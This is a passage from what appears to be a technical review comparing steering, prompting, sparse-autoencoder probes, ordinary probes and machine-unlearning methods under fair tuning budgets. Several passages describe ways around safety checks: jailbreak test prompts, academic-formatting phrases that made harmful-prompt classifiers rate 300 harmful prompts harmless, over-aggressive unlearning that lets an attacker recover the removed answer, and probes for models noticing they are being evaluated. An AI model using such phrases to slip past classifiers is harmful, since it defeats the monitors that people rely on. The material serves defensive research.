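| Hundia and colleagues | 110, or 15 with the layer shortcut | no comparison in the main results |
| Wu and colleagues | 14 at each layer | 1 |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 20 for each feature | 1 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte (traits) | up to about 11 for each method and coherence level | 5 ready-made instructions, with no search |
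| Xenos and colleagues | 11 for difference in means, up to 924 for CCS | 1 short template |

These counts don't include tuning that a team reuses from earlier work. For example, for single-layer steering towards traits, Heyman and Vandeputte mostly used layers that an earlier study had found most effective.

The imbalance in trials matters a great deal for steering's narrow wins over prompting, but it doesn't undermine the results where prompting won. On AxBench, difference in means and SAE features lost to a single prompt despite having more trials, and trying more prompts could only have widened the gap.

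A-PSR beat the prompt by 0.045 points on the 9B model. Suppose someone wrote 14 prompts for each concept and the prompts' true scores were normally distributed. The best prompt would score about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so choosing it would close the gap if the standard deviation were just 0.026 points on the two-point scale. Choosing from a few noisy ratings would require a larger spread, but still not a large one. On the 2B model, A-PSR led by 0.14, so the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.08. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how much AxBench scores vary between prompts for the same concept.

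The results for CCS include a clearer sign of a weak prompt. On TruthfulQA, the prompt lowered Gemma-2-9B's score from 79.5 to 71.9, while CCS reached 92.2. A search that included an empty prompt would have beaten 71.9. It still might not have matched CCS, but the lead over prompting would have been about 13 points instead of 20.

Xenos and colleagues also compared the methods over conversations of 20 turns. At the start, 93% of the answers with CCS and 91% of those with a prompt were fluent and on the concept. By the end, these shares had fallen to 80% and 71%. All the prompted answers remained fluent, but more of them dropped the concept. The prompted model received the instruction only at the start, while CCS changed the activations at every turn. A fairer baseline would repeat the instruction at each turn, which a developer could easily do.

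Giving prompting and steering an equal search would not be hard. A team that tests a vector at 14 strengths can ask a language model for 14 prompts, score them on the same validation questions, and keep the best one for each behaviour. The prompts should differ in substance, so some should include worked examples, some should repeat the instruction, and one should be empty. If a judge rates the outputs, its ratings count as supervision for both methods because they help choose the configuration.

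Developers can also use prompting and steering together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this with formatting instructions, such as writing without commas. On its own, the prompt beat every steering method on two of the four models, by 14 points on Gemma-2-9B, and the best steering method did better on the other two. When they added a single-layer version of their steering method to the prompt, the share of instructions that the models followed rose by 7 to 24 points, while coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points. However, the prompt was again untuned, and they did not report whether rewording or repeating the instruction would have helped as much.

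## Do sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes once those are improved?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes rarely beat ordinary probes when researchers put similar effort into both. An ordinary probe is trained directly on a model's activations, while an SAE probe is trained on the features that an SAE extracts from them. SAE probes did better in early results, but much of that advantage disappeared once researchers gave ordinary probes a good way to combine information from different tokens.

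It was reasonable to expect SAE probes to win, because if a few features capture the concept a probe has to detect, the probe can fit fewer accidental patterns in its training data. This should help most when training examples are scarce, mislabelled or unlike the ones the probe is later used on.

### Two favourable results

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons, and presented the results as preliminary. They trained one logistic regression on SAE features and another on raw activations, and chose the penalty for each on the same validation set.

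Each token has its own activations, so a probe needs a way to turn them into one prediction for the whole text. It can use only the last token, or it can use max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each activation across all the tokens. Bricken and colleagues tried both options with SAE features and with raw activations. With max-pooling, SAE features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on synthetic test prompts. On a dataset labelled "human", raw activations did slightly better for the larger of their two models.

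The clearest gain came on prompts translated into other languages and text encodings, where the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. However, the SAE had an advantage because Bricken and colleagues had included extra biology text in its training data.

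Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels then tried SAE probes on more than 60 classification datasets in a two-week project. SAE probes beat the best of five ordinary methods in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When they deliberately mislabelled 30% of the training examples, SAE probes won on over 40% of the datasets. Their blog post, originally called *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

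A method that wins 27% of the time can be a useful option, but only if users can tell when to choose it. The post counted wins on test data, which users don't have when they choose a method.

### The quiver of arrows

The full paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

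The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten hyperparameter settings for each. To build an SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They used three SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

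They call their test the "quiver of arrows". A user has a quiver of methods, *B*, and picks the one with the highest validation AUC. The test measures how much the user gains if the quiver also contains SAE probes:

gain = AUC<sub>test</sub>(*B* with SAE probes) − AUC<sub>test</sub>(*B*)

Each term is the test AUC of whichever method the user would have picked. Suppose logistic regression gets 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test set, while an SAE probe gets 0.92 and 0.89. Adding the SAE probe makes the user switch to it, which lowers the test AUC by 0.01. Adding a method can therefore lower the result, because the winner's curse affects the choice between methods as well as between configurations.

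With up to 1,024 training examples, the user would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples, and 19 ratios of positive to negative examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any size or ratio. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

The results for the smallest training sets depend partly on a tie-breaking rule. With few examples, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and the study then picked an SAE probe. Picking an ordinary probe instead would have brought the measured gain, positive or negative, closer to zero.

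When the training labels are wrong, the validation labels are wrong too, so users can't rely on them to choose a method. For this case, the paper compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no average gain. This reversed the blog post's most promising result. The post had also used logistic regression, so a stronger baseline can't explain the reversal. The paper used a smaller SAE and more datasets but did not test which change mattered.

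SAE probes also tended to do worse on data unlike their training examples. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. Bricken and colleagues found the opposite with translated prompts. The SAEs' training data may explain the difference, since Kantamneni and Engels noted in their post that the Gemma SAEs were trained mainly on English text.

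### Why equal pooling was unfair

These experiments used only the last token, whereas Bricken and colleagues got their best results on synthetic data with max-pooling across tokens. Max-pooling suits SAE features much better than raw activations, so applying it to both favored the SAE probes.

Suppose each token has just two activations, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the model represents some concept as *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Here are two texts of two tokens each:

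| | First token | Second token | After max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Text B | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

The concept has a strength of 2 in the first token of text A and is absent from text B. Max-pooling the raw activations gives both texts the same values, so no probe on those values can distinguish them. An SAE feature for the concept calculates *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> at each token and sets negative values to zero before pooling, so its maximum is 2 for text A and 0 for text B.

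Real activations have the same problem. Each dimension of an activation vector usually mixes many concepts, and max-pooling can take each dimension's value from a different token, so the pooled vector may not resemble the model's state at any point in the text. An SAE feature is more likely to represent one concept, so its maximum shows roughly whether that concept appears anywhere in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the ordinary probe a form of pooling that suits it. Their attention-pooled probe learns two vectors, *q* and *v*. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, the probe's score is

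Σ<sub>t</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub> (*x*<sub>t</sub> · *v*), where *a*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*x*<sub>t</sub> · *q*) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*x*<sub>s</sub> · *q*)

The vector *v* scores each token for the concept, and *q* sets each token's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If *q* and *v* are both (1, −1), the first token of text A gets 98% of the weight and the text scores about 1.9, while text B scores 0. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. It has since become a common choice, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the same formula for one of the probe types it compares.

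The share of datasets on which SAE probes won depended heavily on which side could pool:

| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last row, each side used the form of pooling with the best validation score. The paper says this experiment covered 60 randomly chosen datasets, but it lists results for 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few wins.

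The choice of baseline changes the result on individual datasets. On the task of telling whether a place in New York City is in Manhattan, the best SAE probe had an AUC of 0.805, ahead of the last-token probe's 0.780 but well behind the attention-pooled probe's 0.872. On identifying tweets that express happiness, the best SAE probe beat the last-token probe by 0.066 but the attention-pooled probe by only 0.002.

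Kantamneni and Engels added a correction to their first post, saying that their results were now "substantially more negative". In a second post, they wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results had repeatedly faded when they worked harder on the baseline. Some wins had also depended on picking the better method by its test score. When they used validation scores instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method to pick.

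### Extra effort for the SAE

A baseline can also outperform another method even when that method gets most of the extra effort. In the Google DeepMind study of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts used new jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts also contained harmful text, for example by asking the model to repeat it in capital letters, so a probe could not rely on alarming words alone. An ordinary linear probe still had an AUC of 0.999.

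The team put much more work into the SAE probes. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed about half the gap. The team also tried training new SAEs on chats from scratch, resetting some features before fine-tuning, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training data. None of these did much better than simple fine-tuning.

The team also varied the number of features in the probe from 1 to 50 and tried two ways of selecting them. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, but SAE probes still did slightly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Max-pooling helped only a little, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the token that ends the user's message.

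This is good evidence that the SAE probes did not lose for lack of effort. But the linear probe was almost perfect, so the SAE probes could at best have tied with it. A harder task would have made it easier for them to show an advantage.

The SAEs also helped the linear probe. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. It removed this and other accidental formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on new prompts.

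### Layers, features and other choices

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there, and this choice favoured ordinary probes. At another layer, a concept might closely match a few SAE features, while at layer 20 it might be spread over hundreds. An ordinary probe can add up many weak signals, but an SAE probe limited to 16 or 128 features may miss most of them. A fairer test would tune the layer separately for each method.

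Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the SAE probes an advantage by choosing which SAEs to use, and how many features, partly from average test scores. They acknowledge that this slightly leaks test data. The benefit was probably small, because they relied on trends over many datasets.

Better SAEs might change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Other researchers have since used the 113 datasets as a benchmark for new methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, uses them to compare a new way of learning features with six kinds of SAE. Winning that comparison would not show that the new features beat an ordinary probe, which is probably a harder test.

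Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on several tasks, including safety-related ones. For the SAE classifiers, they pooled features over tokens, used all of the features instead of a selection, and set each feature to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, while their ordinary classifier used only the last token.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same threshold on their own pooled probes and found that it made the probes worse. But they kept only 128 features, so they did not reproduce the full method. Using every feature may still help, or an attention-pooled baseline might have removed the gain.

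In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that the findings need not conflict, because the two groups used different features, classifiers and baselines. They also warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since both groups tested it. Finding the cause would require varying the pooling and the choice of features while keeping the model, layer, data, number of labels and tuning budget the same. Until then, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe when researchers already know what they want to detect.

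### A test with known features

Nobody knows exactly which concepts a language model represents, so it is hard to tell why an SAE probe fails. The SAE may have missed the concept, or the model may not represent it in a form an SAE could find.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations. They created 16,384 features, each a known direction in a 768-dimensional space, and added up the active ones to make each example. Some features tended to occur together, and others could be active only when a more general feature was, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They then trained five kinds of SAE and checked how well each learned feature detected its best-matching true feature.

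They measured this by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. SAEs can therefore do worse than probes even when every concept is a straight direction in the activations, which is the situation SAEs are designed for.

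The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 is not a fair measure of how much worse SAE probes are. The logistic regressions were trained on labels for each feature, which the SAEs did not have. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treated any SAE activation above zero as a detection, although a few labelled examples might have given a better threshold. And they gave the SAEs only 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because they expect SAEs for real language models to be too small as well.

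### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probing may be the wrong way to judge SAEs, as Sam Marks argued in response to the Google DeepMind result. Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues had themselves raised similar doubts. SAEs learn without labels, so their main use may be to reveal things that nobody thought to label.

Ordinary probes can also help find flaws in a dataset. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two fairly well but seemed to respond mainly to punctuation. This led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The tokens it scored highest were also mostly punctuation, so the probe could have led them to the same flaw.

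The SAE was still easier to use because public tools already describe many of its features. Kantamneni and Engels also think their method with the ordinary probe would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest signal in the data. An ordinary probe gives one combined score, while a researcher can inspect the several features in an SAE probe separately.

Bricken and colleagues had found an SAE feature that linked requests for academic formatting with harmless prompts. When they added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the ordinary one rated almost all of them harmless. The phrases they found without the SAE worked far less well.

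That comparison had the same weakness as the max-pooling comparison. To find phrases without the SAE, Bricken and colleagues looked at the individual activations that the ordinary classifier weighted most heavily, each of which probably mixes many concepts. A stronger baseline would run the whole classifier over a large collection of text and take the phrases it rates most harmless. Kantamneni and colleagues later used a similar method to find the punctuation problem.

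## Which unlearning method wins when each gets its own search?

No unlearning method wins consistently, even when researchers tune each one separately. Gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, has come first, last and in between in such studies. One reason is that unlearning has two aims, forgetting and retention, and the winner can depend on how much lost ability researchers will accept for a given amount of forgetting.

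### How the settings trade forgetting against retained ability

The weighted sum that most unlearning methods minimise can be written with a single weight:

*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>forget</sub>(θ) + λ*L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss uses examples of what the model should forget (the forget set), and the retain loss uses examples of what it should keep (the retain set). A larger λ favours retention.

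In gradient difference, the forget loss is the log-probability of the answers to be forgotten, and the retain loss is the ordinary training loss. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which damages other abilities. How far the log-probability falls depends mostly on the learning rate and when the researcher stops training.

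Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes an answer's probability down less strongly as the answer becomes less likely. If *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, the forget loss is (2/β) log(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>), which approaches zero as *r* does. Once an answer has become 100 times less likely, NPO pushes on its log-probability with 77% of the initial force if β is 0.1, but 18% if β is 0.5. SimNPO, a simplified version, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the answer's average log-probability per token. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library and benchmark, pairs each method with the same retain loss that gradient difference uses.

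RMU works on activations instead of answers. At one layer, it pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random vector and holds those on retain-set text near their original values. The layer and the length of the vector are hyperparameters.

The training loss is little help in choosing any of these settings. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked models during unlearning and found that the loss moved steadily in one direction while performance on forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. A researcher therefore has to measure both directly, at several settings and stopping points.

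### Why one shared configuration is unfair

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared nine methods on two models that take images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models had to forget some of 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and keep the rest. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed had given every method the same hyperparameters.

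They first showed that changing a shared learning rate can reverse the result of a comparison between RMU and KL Min, a method related to gradient difference whose retain loss penalises any departure from the original model's predictions. On LLaVA, RMU won clearly at a rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to have no effect, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005.

Other methods need still higher learning rates. IDK, which trains the model to answer "I don't know", had no effect on Qwen's knowledge of fruits at the three lower rates tried. It worked only at the highest, 0.0002, which is 20 times the rate selected for gradient difference on the same model. Across the whole search on LLaVA, many configurations lowered scores on the retained concepts as much as on the forgotten ones. The strongest methods did better than the rest only at settings chosen for them.

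To select a configuration for each method, Chew and colleagues then tried four learning rates for most methods, added a few values of one other hyperparameter for three of them, and scored the model after each of eight passes over the data. The table averages accuracy and text-overlap scores, out of 100, on new images and reworded questions. The lead is the score on retained concepts minus the score on forgotten ones.

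| Method | LLaVA: forgotten concepts | LLaVA: retained concepts | LLaVA: lead | Qwen: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 56.8 | −3.8 | −1.5 |
| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| IDK | 36.6 | 71.0 | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| KL Min | 23.6 | 57.6 | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 31.1 | 59.0 |
| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| MANU | 42.0 | 46.2 | 4.2 | 21.6 |
| LLMU | 38.9 | 40.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
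| Gradient ascent | 36.2 | 36.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

Both winners are old methods. SCRUB trains the model to differ from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to match that copy on the retain set. MANU, a newer method that removes selected neurons, outperformed gradient difference on an earlier benchmark but performed much worse than it here.

The lower half of the table is less reliable. Plain gradient ascent has no retain loss, and Chew and colleagues do not mention one for NPO either, so NPO's last place may not apply to the version that Dorna and colleagues use. The search range probably hurt KL Min's results. On Qwen, the highest learning rate tried was 0.00002, and the search selected it even though it left the model almost unchanged. On LLaVA, the range went up to 0.00005 and KL Min came third. Of the 16 selected learning rates, 11 were the highest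 ones tried, so several methods might do better with a wider search. Chew and colleagues also used only one random seed.

### How the selection score can decide the winner

A search needs a single number to maximise, so researchers have to combine forgetting and retention. Chew and colleagues used the lead in the table, which rises when a method teaches the model more about the retained concepts as well as when it makes the model forget the others. IDK improved LLaVA's lead by 38 points, but 14 of those came from higher scores on retained concepts.

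The ranking also depends on which questions are counted. RMU cut Qwen's accuracy at classifying pictures of the forgotten concepts from 88.8% to 2.5%, but its accuracy on written questions about them only fell from 86.3% to 83.9%. If only the questions with pictures counted, RMU would rise from fourth place to second on Qwen.

Dorna and colleagues found a larger reversal on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on the full set, then tested eight methods for removing 400 of the pairs. They report 27 tuning trials per method, but the grids they list contain 20 to 27 configurations.

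They scored forgetting, utility and privacy from 0 to 1. Forgetting measures how little of the 400 answers the model can still produce, and utility measures its other abilities. Privacy measures how closely the model resembles the retain model when an attacker tries to work out which texts were in its training data. The retain model never saw the 400 answers and is the ideal result of unlearning. The last two columns of the table are harmonic means.

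| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Forgetting and utility | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
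| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Gradient difference ranks first on the two-part score, which combines forgetting and utility, but last when privacy is added. SimNPO goes from sixth to first. In the bottom row, a model that never saw the answers gets only 0.31 for forgetting, because it can still guess some of the wording. Its two-part score, calculated with the same formula as the other rows, is 0.47, lower than the scores of six of the eight methods. (The paper prints 0.58, the same as the model's three-part score.) A search that maximises the two-part score will therefore tend to choose settings that forget too much.

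Unlearning too aggressively can reveal the answer it was meant to remove. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, turned 84 of the TOFU questions into multiple-choice ones. After unlearning with NPO, the right answer had often become the least likely option, so an attacker could find it by picking that option.

The three-part ranking also has a problem, because Dorna and colleagues selected every configuration by the two-part score. They left privacy out of the selection because the privacy score requires a retain model, and a developer who had one would not need unlearning. Their ranking shows what happens when developers tune on what they can measure, but it does not show how much privacy each method could achieve. Gradient difference might have done much better if they had stopped it earlier. No SimNPO configuration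 in the grid had a two-part score above 0.49, so the search had little opportunity to select one that forgot too much. This may partly explain why SimNPO ranked first.

### Tuning on the data to be forgotten

Dorna and colleagues also selected configurations by how well the model forgot the same 400 answers used in the final evaluation. In ordinary machine learning this would be tuning on the test set. They argue that it is legitimate here because those answers, the forget set, are everything the model is meant to forget. A developer who has to remove them can keep checking for them and adjusting the settings until they are gone.

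This argument works best when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number, and is weaker for a concept. Chew and colleagues found that models could seem to have forgotten a landmark in the training pictures but still recognise it in new ones. Because they had only five training images per concept, they selected configurations on those and kept ten others for the final test. Dangerous knowledge is more like a landmark than a card number, since a user can ask for it in many ways.

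In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people, and chose hyperparameters using people who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. This tests how well a method handles a new removal request with settings chosen beforehand, whereas tuning on the forget set tests how well it can do after a search for that request. A comparison should use whichever approach matches how developers will work. If it uses the forget set both to choose settings and to score methods, it also has to allow for the winner's curse.

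Not every method worked well in the tests, even after tuning. With AlphaEdit, which edits the layers thought to store facts, stronger settings lowered scores on the forget and retain sets almost equally.

### Two more thorough searches

Scholten and colleagues compared their method, Partial Model Collapse (PMC), with six older ones on the TOFU benchmark. PMC samples several of the model's answers to a sensitive question, selects the one least like the model's original answer, trains the model on it, and repeats. They ran 100 configurations of each method with five random seeds each, for 500 runs per method.

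They plotted each configuration's forgetting against its retained ability, so they didn't have to choose a single score. The best configurations form a Pareto front, where improving on one measure means losing on the other. PMC extended this front on all three models tested, making them forget more for the same loss of ability. On the largest model, Gemma-3-12B, they ran each configuration only once and left out NPO and another method because of the compute required.

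Each method got the same number of trials, but the search ranges differed. NPO and SimNPO used a fixed learning rate of 0.00001 and ten passes over the data, so their 100 configurations varied only the loss weights and similar settings. PMC used the same learning rate but between 10 and 20 passes. Scholten and colleagues report that the older methods stopped improving after ten passes while PMC continued to improve, which partly justifies the difference. Their plots do not show how well NPO or SimNPO could perform at another learning rate, a setting that made a large difference in Chew and colleagues' results.

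The measure of forgetting, low word overlap with the true answer, also suited PMC, which trains the model to have low overlap with its original answer. The models had learned the true answers almost word for word, so their original answers nearly matched the true ones. Low overlap does not guarantee a sensible reply, and Scholten and colleagues note that PMC's answers were often invented facts or gibberish. A judge that read the answers might therefore have ranked the methods differently.

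Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, did use such a judge, in the second of two stages. They first tuned each method from its recommended settings with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to pick the next configuration. They guided this search with extraction strength, which takes little compute and measures how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. In the second stage, GPT-5.4-mini rated the selected models' answers, including answers to paraphrased questions.

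Yüce and colleagues' final score is the percentage fall in ratings on the forget set minus the percentage fall on the retain set. On TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, RMU scored 85.9, ahead of newer methods such as SatImp (75.6) and SimNPO (62.8). They say this contradicts earlier papers, and that limited tuning often hides how strong older methods are. Their own method, ATWU, scored 91.7. JensUn scored 88.3, but its answers had become repetitive and were preferred to the original model's in only 11% of comparisons. Gradient difference came last with 22.4.

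A first stage that uses little compute allows more trials, but it can select the wrong configuration if its measure ranks configurations differently from the judge. On a smaller Llama model, ATWU and a method called FUNDIAL had almost identical extraction scores, 0.717 and 0.712, but their scores from the judge were 78.1 and 35.4. The first stage may have passed over a FUNDIAL configuration that would have scored higher with the judge. Running the judge on the best few configurations from each search would reduce this risk. The final evaluations were also single runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

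### Averaging weights instead of tuning again

Yang and colleagues propose replacing most of the search with a mixture of models. They unlearn twice at a method's default settings, changing only the random seed. They then mix the weights of the original model, θ<sub>0</sub>, with those of the better unlearned model, θ<sub>1</sub>:

θ = (1 − *a*)θ<sub>0</sub> + *a*θ<sub>1</sub>

The mixture is the original model when *a* is 0 and the unlearned one when *a* is 1. The method searches for the best value of *a*, then mixes the result with the second unlearned model in the same way. Each mixture needs an evaluation but no training. With a Llama model of 3 billion weights, one run of gradient difference took 18 minutes, and scoring a model on one measure took about seven seconds.

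On TOFU, mixing in some of the original model used about 70% less compute than a search with seven training runs, and it usually gave a better model. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods on the 3-billion-weight model from 2.8 points to 1.2. Gradient difference rose from 5.6, the lowest of seven methods, to 7.8, the fourth highest. Much of the original gap seems to have come from where each method's selected configuration fell on the trade-off, since mixing undoes part of the excess forgetting.

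But seven runs is a small search, and a longer one might also have closed some of the gap. Even with mixing, gradient difference scored only 2.2 when a language model judged the quality of its answers, against 6.3 for the original model and 7.8 for the best method. As in the TOFU rankings from Dorna and colleagues, gradient difference does much better on some measures than on others.

### Should heavy tuning count against a method?

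The best method depends on how often a developer will have to repeat the tuning. If a company removes knowledge of biological weapons once, before releasing a model, it can run a long search and should choose the method with the best final result. A company that receives a steady stream of requests to delete personal data would have to repeat the search many times. Yang and colleagues found that the best settings for one model or dataset often failed on another, and in their example, tuning for the new setting took six more runs.

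Even a single search can take a lot of compute for a large model. Ten passes of PMC on Gemma-3-12B took about 200 minutes on one H200 graphics processor, so 100 such runs would take about two weeks. Partly for this reason, most of the comparisons above used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and nobody has shown that their rankings hold for the largest models.

Deducting points for sensitivity to hyperparameters would be a crude way to account for the computing that tuning requires. A method can look sensitive just because someone searched a badly chosen range, as with KL Min on Qwen. It would be more informative to tune each method on one set of removal requests and test it on others with the same settings, as Boglioni and colleagues did. Researchers could then allow a few more trials on each new request and report how much they help. A method that needs a fresh search every time would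 do badly at first and catch up with more trials, and developers could decide whether the extra forgetting is worth the computing.

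## Do representation methods need fewer labels than fine-tuning?

Probes and steering vectors often beat fine-tuning when there are only a handful of labeled examples, but fine-tuning can match them with about a hundred. Many papers also overstate this advantage by counting only the examples used for training and leaving out those used to choose settings.

It is reasonable to expect representation methods to need somewhat fewer labels than fine-tuning. For one square matrix, a rank-8 LoRA trains 16 times as many parameters as a steering vector contains, so it is more able to fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

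### What to count

A full count of supervision has four parts:

1. labels for training, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless, or example answers for the model to imitate
2. validation labels for choosing hyperparameters and deciding when to stop training
3. labelled examples for choosing a layer, a steering coefficient or a type of probe
4. outputs that a judge model scores during tuning.

The third part is easy to overlook. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes to detect whether a model is being tested. It made 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, then used scores on a labelled dataset to pick the best layer for each of the six. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of probe and chose one by its average score on development sets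 with 1,908 labelled examples.

Even the training labels can be undercounted. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* used between one and ten positive examples but many negative ones. It also used GPT-4o-mini to generate extra positives. Doubling the positives with generated examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, so the generated examples were useful supervision too.

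Adding the four parts into one total makes little sense, because a yes-or-no label takes much less work than a written answer. A comparison should instead list each part separately for each method. AxBench, for example, gives its methods a shared training set of 144 examples per concept, which equalises the first part but not the fourth.

### Earlier mistakes with small datasets

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually test it by hiding most of the labels in an existing dataset. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues pointed out that researchers often hid only training labels. On SVHN, a collection of photographed digits, many papers trained with 1,000 labels but tuned on a validation set of about 7,000, whereas anyone who had 8,000 labels would train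 on most of them.

Oliver and colleagues gave 1,000 tuning trials to each semi-supervised method and to an ordinary classifier trained only on the labelled images. In an earlier paper, one of the methods had cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4%. With equal tuning, it cut the error rate from 20.3% to 16.4%. The gain fell from 22.5 points to 3.9, although the two papers also used different networks.

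They also calculated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 validation examples. That figure comes from a bound that holds for any error rate. At an error rate of 5%, about 1,800 examples would be enough, still more than the 1,000 training labels. *DMT* (2020), a later semi-supervised method, responded to this criticism by tuning on 200 images instead of the usual 5,000. With 200 images, each one changes the accuracy by half a point, so DMT measured the probability that the model gave to the correct class, which can reveal smaller differences.

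*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) found the same problem in work on language models. Researchers claimed that a model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, but they had used many more to choose the prompt's wording. When Perez and colleagues used only five examples to choose prompts by cross-validation, which holds out each example in turn, they closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. They recommend comparing any method tuned on a large validation set with ordinary supervised learning on the training and validation labels combined.

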